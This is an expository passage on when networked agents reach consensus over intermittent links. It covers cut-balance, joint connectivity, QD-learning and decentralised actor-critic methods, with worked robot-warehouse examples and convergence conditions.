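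Suppose cut-balance holds at every step for every group, each agent keeps at least weight $\eta$ on its own value, and every other nonzero weight is also at least $\eta$. Then every agent's value converges, without any assumption about connectivity. Two agents converge to the same value if they are connected by a chain of links that each recur infinitely often. If the team eventually splits into groups that stop communicating with each other for good, each group still settles on a value of its own.

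Doubly stochastic weights always satisfy cut-balance. For a group of $n$ agents, the group's rows of the mixing matrix sum to $n$, and so do its columns. Both sums include the weights that members give one another. Subtracting these leaves the weight the group gives to outsiders in the rows and the weight outsiders give to the group in the columns, so the two are equal. A learning team would use doubly stochastic weights anyway, so that every agent's rewards count equally. As long as these weights stay above a floor, they also let the team agree however long the waits become.

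In the three-agent counterexample only one agent listens at each step, so cut-balance fails every time. Bentaibi and colleagues describe an extension that lets agents make up the imbalance later by comparing influence over whole intervals. The influence a group receives may be at most $K$ times the influence it exerts, with the same $K$ for every interval. The counterexample fails this test as well, because in cycle $k$ agent 2 listens $k+1$ times for each time that another agent listens to it. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis give a continuous-time example of the same failure, in which a middle agent swings between two others forever while the ratio of influences grows. Making the ratio grow more slowly doesn't help, because stretching the time axis slows the growth but leaves the path of the values unchanged.

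One can also often check cut-balance without knowing who will meet whom, so it covers teams whose meetings depend on the agents' values, such as robots that drive to the shelf they currently rate highest. In one example from Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis, agents listen only to others whose values are within 1 of their own. All the values converge, and any two final values are either equal or at least 1 apart.

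The approach of Bentaibi and colleagues does not require balance. It works because averaging never widens the gap between agents, even in bad periods. If good periods of a fixed length keep recurring, and each shrinks the gap by at least a fixed factor, the agents agree whatever happens in between.

They turn this idea into a more general condition for continuous time, and state that it carries over to discrete steps. The condition uses a sequence of times $t_1, t_2, \dots$ that goes to infinity, and the record of how the agents influence one another from each $t_n$ onward. If these records approach a limiting pattern as $n$ grows, and one agent can reach all the others through links that never die out in that pattern, the whole team agrees. For example, a link might be live from time $n^2$ to $n^2+n$ and then dead until $(n+1)^2$, for each $n$. The dead periods grow without limit, but so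 do the live ones, so the link's record from $n^2$ onward approaches that of a permanent link as $n$ grows.

Another of their theorems requires only one contact between every pair of agents in the limiting pattern, in either direction. With three agents, for example, agent 1 could listen to agent 2 and then to agent 3, after which agent 2 listens to agent 3, all within five time units. The $n$-th such episode can start at time $6^n$ or even later, and the agents will still agree, whatever other bounded influences they have on one another. This is because if the gap between the highest and lowest values stopped shrinking, one agent would have to stay at the top and another at the bottom, but a link between those two in either direction would move one of them.

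Neither approach makes the other unnecessary. Robot 2's stays keep doubling, so viewed from late in its schedule, it seems to settle at one end of the hall for good. The link to the other end therefore disappears from the limiting pattern, and the conditions of Bentaibi and colleagues fail. The robots still agree because their links are two-way, which means cut-balance holds.

### When the agents also learn

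All this assumes that nothing but averaging changes the values. For learning agents the earlier bound $D_{k+1}\le\rho D_k+c$ still applies from window to window, but the amount $c$ that learning adds to the disagreement now depends on the length of the window. If $\alpha_t$ is the size of the learning step at time $t$, and a step of size one can add at most $G$, then window $k$ adds at most

$$c_k \;=\; G\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window } k}\alpha_t .$$

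(If all the averaging comes at the end of the window, $\rho$ multiplies $c_k$ as well.) Suppose the same contraction factor $\rho<1$ works for every window, however long. With two-way links, this is true if each window contains $N-1$ stretches whose union graphs are connected. The disagreement then vanishes if the sums do, so it depends on how much learning happens during each wait.

A common step size is $\alpha_t=1/t$, which turns an estimate into a running average. The step sizes between times $T_k$ and $T_{k+1}$ then add up to about $\ln(T_{k+1}/T_k)$.

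| Windows | Sum of learning steps in a window | Bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length $B$ | about $B/t$ | falls like $1/t$ |
| Ending at $k^2$ | about $2/k$ | falls like $1/\sqrt t$ |
| Doubling in length | about $\ln 2 = 0.69$ | stays near $G\ln 2/(1-\rho)$ |

The waits may grow without limit, but as a share of the time that has passed they must shrink to zero.

A small example shows that the disagreement in the last row is real and not just the result of a loose bound. Two robots estimate the value of a shelf. Robot 1's rewards there average 84 and robot 2's average 0, so the team average is 42. The example ignores noise and assumes that both robots hold 42 after each meeting. Between meetings, each robot moves towards its own average. With steps of $1/t$, its distance from that average is multiplied by $T_k/T_{k+1}$ by the next meeting. If the total elapsed time doubles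 from one meeting to the next, each robot gets halfway, so they hold 63 and 21 before every meeting. If they instead meet at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the gap between their estimates shrinks, from 14.6 just before the meeting at step 121 to 1.7 just before the one at step 10,201.

Smaller step sizes allow longer waits. With $\alpha_t = 1/(t\ln t)$, the step sizes in the $k$-th doubling window sum to about $1/k$, so the disagreement still vanishes. But the agents learn very slowly, because the step sizes sum to only about 3.4 over the first million steps, compared with 14.4 for $1/t$. Larger step sizes, such as $t^{-p}$ with $p$ below 1, require waits that are short compared with $t^{p}$. If the windows end at perfect squares, the waits are about $2\sqrt t$, which is short enough for any $p$ above 1/2.

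No step-size rule works for every connection schedule. The step sizes must add up to infinity, or the agents might never get away from a bad starting estimate. But then one can choose waits so long that the step sizes within each wait add up to one or more. Choosing the step sizes therefore requires some idea of how fast the waits will grow.

This calculation is elementary, and a version of it dates back to *Distributed Asynchronous Deterministic and Stochastic Gradient Optimization Algorithms* (Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans, 1984). There, processors that minimise a cost function together need bounded waits if their step size is constant, but if the steps decrease, they converge even when the waits grow without bound. In the journal version (Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans, 1986), the steps must stay within constant factors of $1/n$ at time $n$, and every link must carry at least one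 message between times $B_1 n^\beta$ and $B_1(n+1)^\beta$ for each $n$, where $B_1>0$ and $\beta\ge1$ are constants. With $\beta = 2$ and $B_1=1$, these windows end at square numbers.

They also limit the number of messages in each window, and the three-agent counterexample shows why a condition like this is necessary. Cycle $k$ of that example ends at step $k^2+5k$, so the links recur often enough to satisfy the timing condition with $\beta=2$. But the cycle contains $2k+4$ messages, which grows without limit, and the agents fail to agree even without learning.

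To prove that the learning converges, Tsitsiklis and colleagues assume that no processor's expected step increases a shared cost function. A robot with a private reward doesn't satisfy this assumption, because what it learns from its own parcels can move its estimate away from the team average. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply to such robots, but the result on communication still does.

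The push that drives agents apart can also depend on how far apart they already are. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronization of Coupled Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, study agents whose own dynamics can widen the differences between them. In one example, two agents are connected only for the one unit of time before each perfect square ($t = 1, 4, 9, \dots$). If their difference grows at a constant rate $L$ whenever they are disconnected, it diverges, however strong their coupling is when they are connected. If the rate instead falls as $L/t$, they reach agreement, at least for $L<1$. In general, Yang and colleagues show that the agents agree if the number of connected windows so far, minus a multiple of the accumulated growth rate, goes to infinity.

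Constant pulls can be harmless if they don't conflict. In *Reaching an Optimal Consensus*, Shi, Johansson and Hong (2011) let each agent average with its neighbours while also moving towards its own set of best values, with a pull that doesn't fade over time. They assume that these sets share at least one point, which is not true of the two robots whose rewards average 84 and 0. When links are two-way, infinite joint connectivity is enough for the agents to agree on a point that is best for all of them, even with no limit on the waits. Once they reach it, they stay together during a wait because the point is already in every agent's set.

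## Q-learning over links that fail at random

Radio links often fail unpredictably, for reasons such as interference or a lost packet. The wait between two contacts can then last any number of steps, so no window length is guaranteed. In 2012, Kar and colleagues showed that agents with private costs can still learn the team's optimal Q-function with QD-learning, as long as the failures at different steps are independent. Lim and Lee (2024), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed Q-Learning*, credit them with the first study of distributed Q-learning in which each agent observes only its own reward.

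### One state, many private costs

One of their examples is a building full of temperature sensors. The state describes the conditions that affect the building, and a central controller chooses the actions, such as how much to heat. Each sensor is an agent, and its cost could be the squared difference between the temperature it measures and the desired one. The goal is to find the policy that minimises the discounted sum of costs, averaged over all agents. Every agent observes the state and the action, but only its own cost. The sensors may not have the energy or bandwidth to send all their costs to the controller at every step.

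Each agent $i$ therefore keeps its own table $Q_i$. When the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and state $s'$ follows, the agent changes a single entry:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) - \beta_k \sum_{j\in \mathcal N_i(t)} \big[Q_i(s,a)-Q_j(s,a)\big] + \alpha_k\big[c_i+\gamma \min_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\big].$$

The sum runs over the agents in contact with agent $i$ at step $t$ and pulls its entry towards theirs. The last bracket is the ordinary Q-learning correction, based on the agent's own latest cost $c_i$. It contains a minimum because the entries are costs. All agents know which entry is due for an update, so each needs to send only one number per step. The index $k$ counts the earlier visits to this state and action, and the two gains are

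$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha_0}{(k+1)^{\tau_1}}, \qquad \beta_k=\frac{\beta_0}{(k+1)^{\tau_2}}.$$

### Why averaging must fade more slowly than learning

With $1/2 < \tau_1 \le 1$, random costs average out and the agent does not get stuck near its starting estimate. The averaging gain $\beta_k$ must shrink more slowly than $\alpha_k$, so that $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ goes to infinity.

Suppose two robots estimate the cost of clearing a shelf, a task that ends after one step. Robot 1's costs average 84 and robot 2's average 0, and their link works half the time. Learning pushes their estimates towards a gap of 84, while averaging pulls them together. If the link works with probability $p$, the two effects balance on average at a gap of about

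$$\frac{84\,\alpha_k}{\alpha_k+2p\,\beta_k}.$$

With $\alpha_k=1/(k+1)$ and $\beta_k=\alpha_k/2$, the robots settle at 70 and 14, a gap of 56, however long they learn. If $\beta_k$ is instead $0.5/(k+1)^{0.2}$, the average gap is about 4 after 100 visits and 0.1 after 10,000.

The deterministic theorems required every weight in use to stay above some positive minimum, but here the averaging weights shrink to zero. This does no harm because they shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite. In the earlier example, where 29% of the gap between two agents never closed, the weights halved at every step, so their sum was finite.

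The two exponents must be further apart when the costs have heavier tails. The theorem assumes that the costs have finite moments of order $2+\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon>0$, and requires $\tau_2<\tau_1-1/(2+\varepsilon)$. For normally distributed costs, which have finite moments of every order, any positive $\tau_2$ below $\tau_1$ works. If the costs have finite moments only up to an order slightly above 2, $\tau_2$ has to be almost 1/2 lower than $\tau_1$.

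### Progress on average instead of within a window

The graph condition is connectivity in mean, which requires the average $\bar L$ of the graph Laplacians $L_t$ to have a positive second-smallest eigenvalue. If $x$ is a vector of the agents' values, $x^\top L_t x$ is the sum of $(x_i-x_j)^2$ over the live links, so it measures the disagreement between agents that can communicate at step $t$. For $\bar L$, the sum runs over all possible links, each weighted by its probability of being live. The second-smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when this weighted sum is positive for every $x$ whose entries are not all equal.

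In the hall where a coin toss decides which end robot 2 can reach, the average Laplacian is

$$\bar L=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0, 1/2 and 3/2. Each single draw has a second-smallest eigenvalue of zero, because one robot is always cut off. If the two robots in contact meet halfway, the sum of squared deviations from the average falls by at least a quarter per step in expectation. The proofs for guaranteed windows had to measure progress over $B$ steps, since one step might achieve nothing. With random links, every step makes progress on average, even though many individual steps are wasted.

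Long waits are rare. The chance that ten tosses in a row all give the same link is 1 in 512, and for twenty tosses it is about 1 in 524,000. In a million steps, the longest wait is typically around 20. The longest wait by step $t$ grows only like $\log t$, so it becomes a vanishing share of the elapsed time. With learning steps of $1/t$, the amount of learning during even the longest waits therefore shrinks toward zero, which did not happen in the schedule where the waits kept doubling.

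The condition also covers gossip protocols, in which one randomly chosen pair of agents talks at each step. But each graph must be independent of everything that happened before it, and also of the current state and action. (Zhang and colleagues later put a similar condition on the average of random weights in actor-critic learning.)

### The theorem and its proof

If the controller tries every action in every state infinitely often, then with probability one every agent's table converges to $Q^*$, the optimal Q-function for the team-average cost. Each agent can then read off an optimal policy. Unlike in pure averaging, the limit doesn't depend on the starting tables. The controller may choose actions by almost any rule, including one that depends on the whole history.

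The proof first shows that the tables stay bounded. It then follows one entry from visit to visit and shows that averaging eventually outweighs the differences between the agents' costs. This step also shows that the disagreement after $k$ visits falls faster than $k^{-\tau}$ for every positive $\tau$ below $\tau_1-\tau_2-1/(2+\varepsilon)$. When the costs are normally distributed, with $\tau_1=1$ and $\tau_2=0.2$, this holds for every positive $\tau$ below 0.8.

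The last step is to show that the average of all the tables converges to $Q^*$. The rows and columns of a Laplacian sum to zero, so exchanging values never changes this average, which follows almost the same path as the table of a single Q-learner who sees the average cost. The paths differ because each agent takes the minimum over its own table. If one agent rates two actions at 0 and 10 and another rates them at 10 and 0, each finds a minimum of 0, but the average table has 5 for both actions and so a minimum of 5. This error is at most proportional to the disagreement between the agents, so it vanishes as they come to agree. The average then converges to $Q^*$ because of the discount factor, as in ordinary Q-learning.

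Kar and colleagues also simulated 40 agents on a circle who could communicate only with their nearest neighbours, over links that each failed half the time. There were two states and two actions, so each agent's table had four entries. Each agent's average cost for each entry was a random number between 0 and 400, and the noise around it had a variance of 40, or a standard deviation of about 6. The discount factor was 0.7, and the exponents were 1 for learning and 0.2 for averaging. In a single random run, a randomly chosen agent learned at a rate reasonably close to that of a central Q-learner with access to all the costs, and ten randomly chosen agents reached agreement on all four entries. The run is a fair test of sharing because costs differed much more between agents than they varied within each agent, but with only four entries it is a very small test of learning.

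The method's main practical problem, which a table with four entries avoids, is that agents average an entry only when the team visits it. In a large table, most entries would rarely be averaged or learned. The agents also need to see the full state and every action, and their messages must arrive without noise or rounding. The method distributes only the learning; the controller chooses the actions. The theorem gives no rate of convergence to $Q^*$. Lim and Lee later proved finite-time bounds for a related method on a fixed network, and Maity, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did so for changing networks in *Variance-Reduced Q-Learning over Static and Time-Varying Networks*.

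### Failures that last

A failed link often stays down for a while because the obstacle blocking it hasn't moved. For pure averaging, this persistence doesn't prevent agreement. Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2008), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Consensus Over Random Networks*, first settled the case where the network is drawn independently at each step. When every agent keeps some weight on its own value, agents agree with probability one if and only if the second-largest eigenvalue of the average weight matrix is below one in absolute value. Equivalently, at least one agent must be able to reach all the others in the average network, so the result also covers one-way links.

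They later extended this to stationary ergodic processes, whose probabilities stay fixed over time and match long-run frequencies. An example is a link that works whenever a slowly drifting signal is strong enough. The condition on the average matrix stays the same. In such a process, any event with positive probability keeps happening. This includes stretches of steps that shrink the gap by a fixed factor, which are enough for agreement if they keep recurring.

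A Markov chain, in which the next graph depends only on the current one, is a simple model of persistence. *Convergence Results for the Linear Consensus Problem Under Markovian Random Graphs* (Matei, Baras and Somarakis, 2013) studies chains that can get from any graph to any other. When the weights are doubly stochastic and each agent keeps some weight on its own value, the agents reach the plain average of their starting values if and only if the union of all the chain's graphs is strongly connected.

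Persistence does affect the speed, and the average graph doesn't show by how much. Suppose robot 2 switches ends with probability $q$ at each step, and the estimates start at 84, 0 and 0 as it meets robot 1. That meeting halves the gap, and as before, the gap halves again only when robot 2 changes partners. Reducing it a hundredfold takes seven halvings, the first meeting plus six switches, which is $1+6/q$ steps on average.

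| Chance of switching at each step | Average stay | Average steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (regular shuttle) | 1 | 7 |
| 1/2 (coin toss) | 2 | 13 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 61 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 601 |

In every row, robot 2 spends half its time at each end in the long run, so the average graph and its eigenvalues are the same across rows.

These results don't involve learning. *Distributed Averaging With Random Network Graphs and Noises* (2017) comes a little closer. It proves that noisy averaging over Markov graphs reaches agreement on the average, given a similar condition on the long-run average graph and some other conditions. QD-learning would probably also tolerate persistent failures if they are independent of the state, because long waits are still exponentially rare in a finite Markov chain and little learning happens during any one of them. But the theorem of Kar and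 colleagues doesn't cover this case.

### Links that depend on the state or on the agents' estimates

If the state includes the robots' positions, as in the warehouse, it determines which links work. QD-learning can then fail even on the regular shuttle. Suppose robot 2 alternates between the two ends, the robots have no choice of action, and at every step their costs are 84, 0 and 0. With a discount factor of 1/2, the correct entry is 56 for both positions of robot 2. But the robots average the entry for the left end only when robot 2 is there, and at those times robot 3 is always out of range. In the same way, robot 1 never takes part in averaging the entry for the right end. The tables converge to these values:

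| Position of robot 2 | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 78.4 | 78.4 | 11.2 | 56 |
| Right end | 123.2 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 56 |

The team average is correct, but no robot has the correct table. In Robot 2's table, the right end looks far better than the left, although the two are equally good. The union graph over any two steps is connected, but each entry only ever uses one of the two links.

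The robots could fix this by averaging their whole tables at every contact. The update that Lim and Lee analyse on a fixed network mixes every entry at every step. Both links of the shuttle would then carry all the entries, but the robots would have to send a whole table each time instead of a single number.

Contact can also depend on the estimates themselves, for instance when each robot drives to its current estimate of the best location. In *Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization with State-Dependent Communication*, Lobel, Ozdaglar and Feijer (2010) let the chance of contact fall as a power of the distance between two agents' estimates. In their example, two agents try to minimize the sum of their costs, $-x$ and $2x$, over $x\ge 0$, so the best point is 0. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the first agent's estimate rises by $\alpha$ at every step without contact, while the second's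 falls towards 0. After $j$ such steps the estimates are at least $\alpha j$ apart, and the chance of contact is at most $(\alpha j)^{-C}$. If $C$ is greater than 1, these chances have a finite sum, so after every contact there is a fixed positive probability that it was the last. With probability one, contact eventually stops forever and the first agent's estimate grows without bound. The chance of contact is positive at every step, and would have been enough to prevent this if it had stayed constant.

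Shrinking the steps fast enough prevents this. For example, with steps of $1/(k\ln k)$, the distance between the agents grows at most like $\ln\ln k$. Their chance of contact then falls so slowly that they keep making contact, and they converge to the best point with probability one. Lobel and colleagues can relax the condition on the step sizes if the agents' estimates must stay within bounded regions, because the chance of contact then never falls below a fixed level. Warehouse walls bound the robots' positions in this way. But a radio with a hard limit on its range doesn't fit the model, because the chance of contact beyond that limit is zero. If two robots each settle at a favourite shelf, out of range of each other and of all the other robots, they will never exchange another value, whatever step size they use.

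## Shared critics and private policies

In QD-learning, a central controller chooses the actions, and each agent keeps a table entry for every joint action. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues let agents choose their own actions and replaced the table with a short vector of weights, which each agent uses to estimate the team's Q-function and averages with its neighbours'. Agents do not share their policies. The convergence proof requires the network to reduce disagreement at every step, at least in expectation. The regular shuttle between two parked robots does not meet this condition, even though it brings the robots to agreement quickly.

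### The gradient each agent can compute

Because the team maximises its long-run average reward $J$, the Q-function measures rewards relative to that average. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected sum of the differences between each step's reward and $J$, starting when the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$.

The policy gradient theorem multiplies $Q(s,a)$ by a factor that depends only on agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ and its parameters $\theta_i$. The other agents' policies do not appear in this factor because the agents choose their actions independently given the state. The probability of a joint action is therefore a product of the agents' individual action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which only one term depends on $\theta_i$.

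Zhang and colleagues also give a version that separates an agent's own contribution from everyone else's:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(s,a_i)\,\mathrm{Adv}_i(s,a)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Adv}_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b \pi_i(s,b)\,Q(s,b,a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions the other agents took. The local advantage $\mathrm{Adv}_i$ is the Q-value of the agent's action minus the average Q-value under its policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose a robot chooses among three moves with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and their Q-values given the others' moves are 10, 6 and 2. The average is 7, so the local advantages are 3, −1 and −5. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected gradient, because the average doesn't depend on the robot's own choice and the probabilities of its moves always sum to one.

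### One step of the algorithm

In Algorithm 1, agent $i$ holds critic weights $\omega_i$, so that its estimate is $Q(s,a;\omega_i)=\omega_i^\top\phi(s,a)$, along with its policy parameters $\theta_i$ and a running average $\mu_i$ of its own rewards. (The algorithm also allows neural networks, but the theorems don't.) After joint action $a$ in state $s$, each agent does the following:

1. It observes the next state $s'$ and its own reward $r_i$, updates $\mu_i$, picks its next action and sees the others' choices, which together make up $a'$.
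2. It computes its temporal-difference error, the gap between what it expected and what it now expects after one more step: $\delta_i=r_i-\mu_i+Q(s',a';\omega_i)-Q(s,a;\omega_i)$.
3. It corrects its critic, $\tilde\omega_i=\omega_i+\alpha_t\,\delta_i\,\phi(s,a)$.
4. It moves its policy parameters by $\zeta_t\,\mathrm{Adv}_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(s,a_i)$, using its own critic to compute the advantage.
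5. It sends $\tilde\omega_i$ to its current neighbours and sets $\omega_i$ to the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij}(t)\,\tilde\omega_j$.

The agents average at full strength throughout and only their learning steps shrink, whereas in QD-learning the averaging gain shrinks too. The actor's step $\zeta_t$ must also shrink faster than the critic's step $\alpha_t$, so that $\zeta_t/\alpha_t$ goes to zero and the policies hardly change on the timescale at which the critic learns. In the paper's first experiment the steps are $t^{-0.85}$ and $t^{-0.65}$, so after a million steps the actor's step is about a sixteenth of the critic's.

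The agents don't average the $\mu_i$, so each $\mu_i$ approaches its own agent's long-run reward, and only the mean of the $\mu_i$ approaches $J$. This is enough, because averaging the critics also averages the errors $\delta_i$, and their mean contains the team's reward minus the mean of the $\mu_i$.

Algorithm 2 replaces the Q-function with a value function $V(s;v_i)$, whose features depend only on the state. Its temporal-difference error can stand in for the advantage, but only if it contains the team's reward, which no agent sees. So each agent also fits a model $\bar R(s,a;\lambda_i)$ of the team-average reward. The agents average $v_i$, $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ over the network, and each updates its policy with

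$$\tilde\delta_i=\bar R(s,a;\lambda_i)-\mu_i+V(s';v_i)-V(s;v_i)$$

in place of the local advantage. An agent no longer has to wait for the team's next joint action before it can learn from the last one. In exchange, it has more to send, and the reward model brings in an approximation error of its own.

Zhang and colleagues count privacy among the advantages, since agents send neither rewards nor policies, but this protection can be weak. Suppose robots 1 and 2 average their weights equally, receive none from other robots, and communicate again at the next step. Both hold the same weights after the first exchange. When robot 2 then sends its corrected weights, robot 1 can subtract the old ones, work out $\delta_2$, and from it find robot 2's latest reward relative to its running average.

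### A condition on every single step

The paper's Assumption 4.3 gives the conditions that the mixing matrices $A(t)$ must satisfy. The matrices may be random, either because links fail or because the agents choose their partners at random.

- Every row of $A(t)$ sums to one, and every column of its expected value does too. Each nonzero weight is at least some fixed $\eta>0$.
- Agents without a link at step $t$ give each other weight zero.
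- One step of averaging shrinks disagreement in expectation:
$$\Big\|\,\mathbb E\big[A(t)^\top\big(I-\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)A(t)\big]\Big\|<1.$$
- Given the past, $A(t)$ is independent of the next rewards.

The third condition concerns connectivity. If the agents hold values $x$, multiplying the matrix inside the norm by $x^\top$ on the left and $x$ on the right gives the expected sum of squared deviations from the average after one step. The norm is therefore the largest factor by which one step can multiply the squared disagreement, averaged over the random links.

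Cheruiyot and colleagues describe this as a network that is jointly connected within a bounded time, and they also list the norm condition. Neither condition implies the other. Three agents are enough to show this if, at each step, either agents 1 and 2 or agents 2 and 3 average their values.

Strict alternation satisfies uniform joint connectivity with $B=2$. The schedule is not random, so the expectation at each step is the matrix for the current pair. If the three agents hold 84, 84 and 0 when agents 1 and 2 meet, nothing changes, so the norm is 1. The norm is also 1 when the other pair meets. The assumption therefore fails, although two consecutive steps together at least halve the distance from the average.

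If a fair coin now chooses the pair at each step, the expected squared disagreement again falls by at least a quarter. It falls by exactly a quarter from evenly spaced values such as 84, 42 and 0. The norm is therefore 3/4 and the assumption holds, although uniform joint connectivity fails.

The alternating schedule fails the assumption, yet it converges faster than the coin-flip schedule. Its factor of 1/2 applies to the distance from the average, while the coin-flip schedule's factor of 3/4 applies to the squared distance, so the table gives both on the squared scale.

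| How the team picks the next pair | Worst factor after one step | Worst factor after two steps | Norm condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 1 | 0.25 | fails |
| Fair coin | 0.75 | 0.47 | holds |
| Switch pairs with probability 1/10 | 0.93 | 0.86 | holds |

The last row is the persistent shuttle, where the next pair to meet depends on the current one. It satisfies the condition because the other pair always has some chance of meeting next. In this respect the condition is milder than QD-learning's, which requires the graphs at different steps to be independent.

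But the expectation has to be read as conditional on the past. Suppose a coin toss decides whom robot 2 visits first, and the robot strictly alternates after that. Averaged over the toss, the factor is 3/4 at every step, so the condition as printed holds. The proof, however, applies the factor conditional on everything that has happened so far, and after the first meeting there is no randomness left.

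In the warehouse, if the state includes the robots' positions and these determine which radios are in range, the past determines the graph. The condition then requires the network to be connected at every step, which short-range radios will not provide.

### Replacing one step with a window

Zhang and colleagues divide the critics' disagreement by the learning step $\alpha_t$ and show that the expected square of this ratio stays bounded, so the expected squared disagreement is at most a constant times $\alpha_t^2$. They assume that the sum of the $\alpha_t^2$ is finite, so the disagreement goes to zero with probability one. The one-step factor appears in this argument, in the matching argument for Algorithm 2, and in the appendix's proof that the critic weights stay bounded. A proof for uniform joint connectivity has to replace the factor in all three places.

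The earlier bound from one window to the next, $D_{k+1}\le\rho D_k+c$, is enough to control the disagreement if the weights are doubly stochastic at every step. With corrections of size at most $g$, the learning in one window adds at most $c=B\,\alpha\,g$, where $\alpha$ is the largest learning step in that window. The paper assumes that the ratio of successive learning steps tends to one, so the steps barely change within a window of fixed length. The disagreement therefore stays within a constant multiple of $\alpha$, as before. For the alternating shuttle, a slightly more careful count gives a long-run bound of about $3\alpha g$ on the disagreement at the end of each round. For the fair coin, the one-step argument gives only a bound of about $6.5\alpha g$ on the root-mean-square disagreement.

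It is less obvious that the critics stay bounded, because $g$ depends on their size. With linear critics, the correction is linear in the critics' parameters. Since the mixing weights are also doubly stochastic, the average of all the critics follows exactly the path of a single critic that sees the team's average reward, however much the agents disagree. (In QD-learning, the minimum over actions prevented this.) The standard theory for one learner then implies that the average stays bounded. The disagreement can add to its own growth only through a term proportional to $\alpha$, which eventually becomes too small to undo the contraction by $\rho$.

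This approach also removes the need for the weights to be independent of the rewards, so links could depend on the robots' positions. Metropolis weights would work. If the columns sum to one only in expectation, the proof is harder because each step shifts the average by a random amount that depends on the disagreement. These shifts must have mean zero given the past at every step, not just over a whole window.

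Published results come close to this version. *A Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses one-way links on a fixed network and states, without working out the details, that the results extend to changing networks that are jointly strongly connected. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines uniform joint connectivity for one-way links, using back-to-back windows, and presents convergence proofs for shared critics and private actors on time-varying networks. Its critics are neural networks and its rewards are discounted, so the result is related to the 2018 theorem but is not the same theorem under a weaker assumption. The paper also credits an earlier paper with a convergent linear actor-critic for time-varying networks with one-way links. Other recent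 work does not address joint connectivity. *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (2025), for instance, assumes a fixed doubly stochastic matrix.

### Where the critics and the policies end up

In their first theorem, Zhang and colleagues show that if the policies are fixed, every agent's critic weights converge with probability one to the same vector $\omega_\theta$. A single temporal-difference learner that saw all the rewards would converge to the same vector. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, and that the policies give every action a positive probability and let the team reach every state from every other. The features must also be linearly independent, and no combination of them may be constant. The last condition is needed because adding the same number to every Q-value leaves $\delta_i$ unchanged, so the agents could not learn that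 number from experience.

The second theorem lets the policies move. The policy parameters converge to stable resting points of the direction in which the agents push them on average. This direction is the true gradient plus an error:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J+\mathbb E\big[\big(\omega_\theta^\top\phi(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(s,a_i)\big].$$

If the features can represent $Q$ well, the error is small and the team ends up near a local optimum of $J$. If they can't, the agents agree on a wrong critic and use it to update their policies. Better communication wouldn't fix this, since a central learner with the same features would make the same mistake. Algorithm 2 has a matching pair of theorems, with one error term for the value function and another for the reward model.

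A local optimum can be well short of the best, even with a perfect critic. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example with two cooperating agents and a single state. The team earns 2 if both choose action $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the first and second agent choose $a$. The expected reward is

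$$J=2pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

The first agent's expected reward is $2q$ for $a$ and $1-q$ for $b$, so $a$ is better only if $q$ is above 1/3. The same threshold applies to the second agent. If both probabilities start below 1/3, each agent correctly learns to choose $b$ more often, and the team settles at a reward of 1. A central controller that could shift probability directly from the pair $(b,b)$ to the pair $(a,a)$ would not get stuck there.

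These agents are stuck because each improves its own policy while treating the other's as fixed. More communication about values wouldn't help, since they already know the Q-function exactly.

### Why the policies can stay private

All the critics estimate the same Q-function, the one for the team-average reward under the current joint policy. They differ only because each agent has seen different rewards, so averaging the critics combines the information from all the agents' rewards.

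The policies have no such common target. Each $\theta_i$ controls a different agent's actions, and the parameter vectors needn't have the same length. To compute its policy gradient, each agent needs only its own policy and the common critic. Everything it needs to know about the others' behaviour comes from their observed actions and the critic.

Making agents agree on their policies could lower their reward. Suppose two robots each go to the left or right shelf, and earn 1 point if they go to different shelves and 0 if they go to the same one. Both can hold the same critic, which rates both ways of splitting up at 1, while one robot learns to go left and the other right, earning 1 point. If averaging their policy parameters made them both go left with the same probability $p$, their expected reward would be $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2.

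Keeping the two parts separate also lets researchers change one without the other. To extend the method to continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues replaced the actor step and kept the critic step unchanged, as they describe in their 2019 review.

### The experiments

The first simulation in the 2018 paper has 20 agents with two actions each, and 20 states. A table covering every state and joint action would have about 21 million entries, while the critic in Algorithm 1 has 10 weights. Zhang and colleagues drew the transition probabilities and features at random, and gave each agent its own average reward between 0 and 4 for every state and joint action. At every step they drew a new random network, independent of the earlier ones, with 38 links. This is a fifth of all possible links and gives each agent about four neighbours on average. The consensus weights were doubly stochastic.

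Each decentralised algorithm was compared with a central version that has access to all the rewards. Both reached about the same long-run return as their central versions and learned similar policies. The agents' value estimates agreed with one another long before learning had finished, but they settled more slowly than the central versions' estimates. The suggested reason for the delay is the time information needs to spread.

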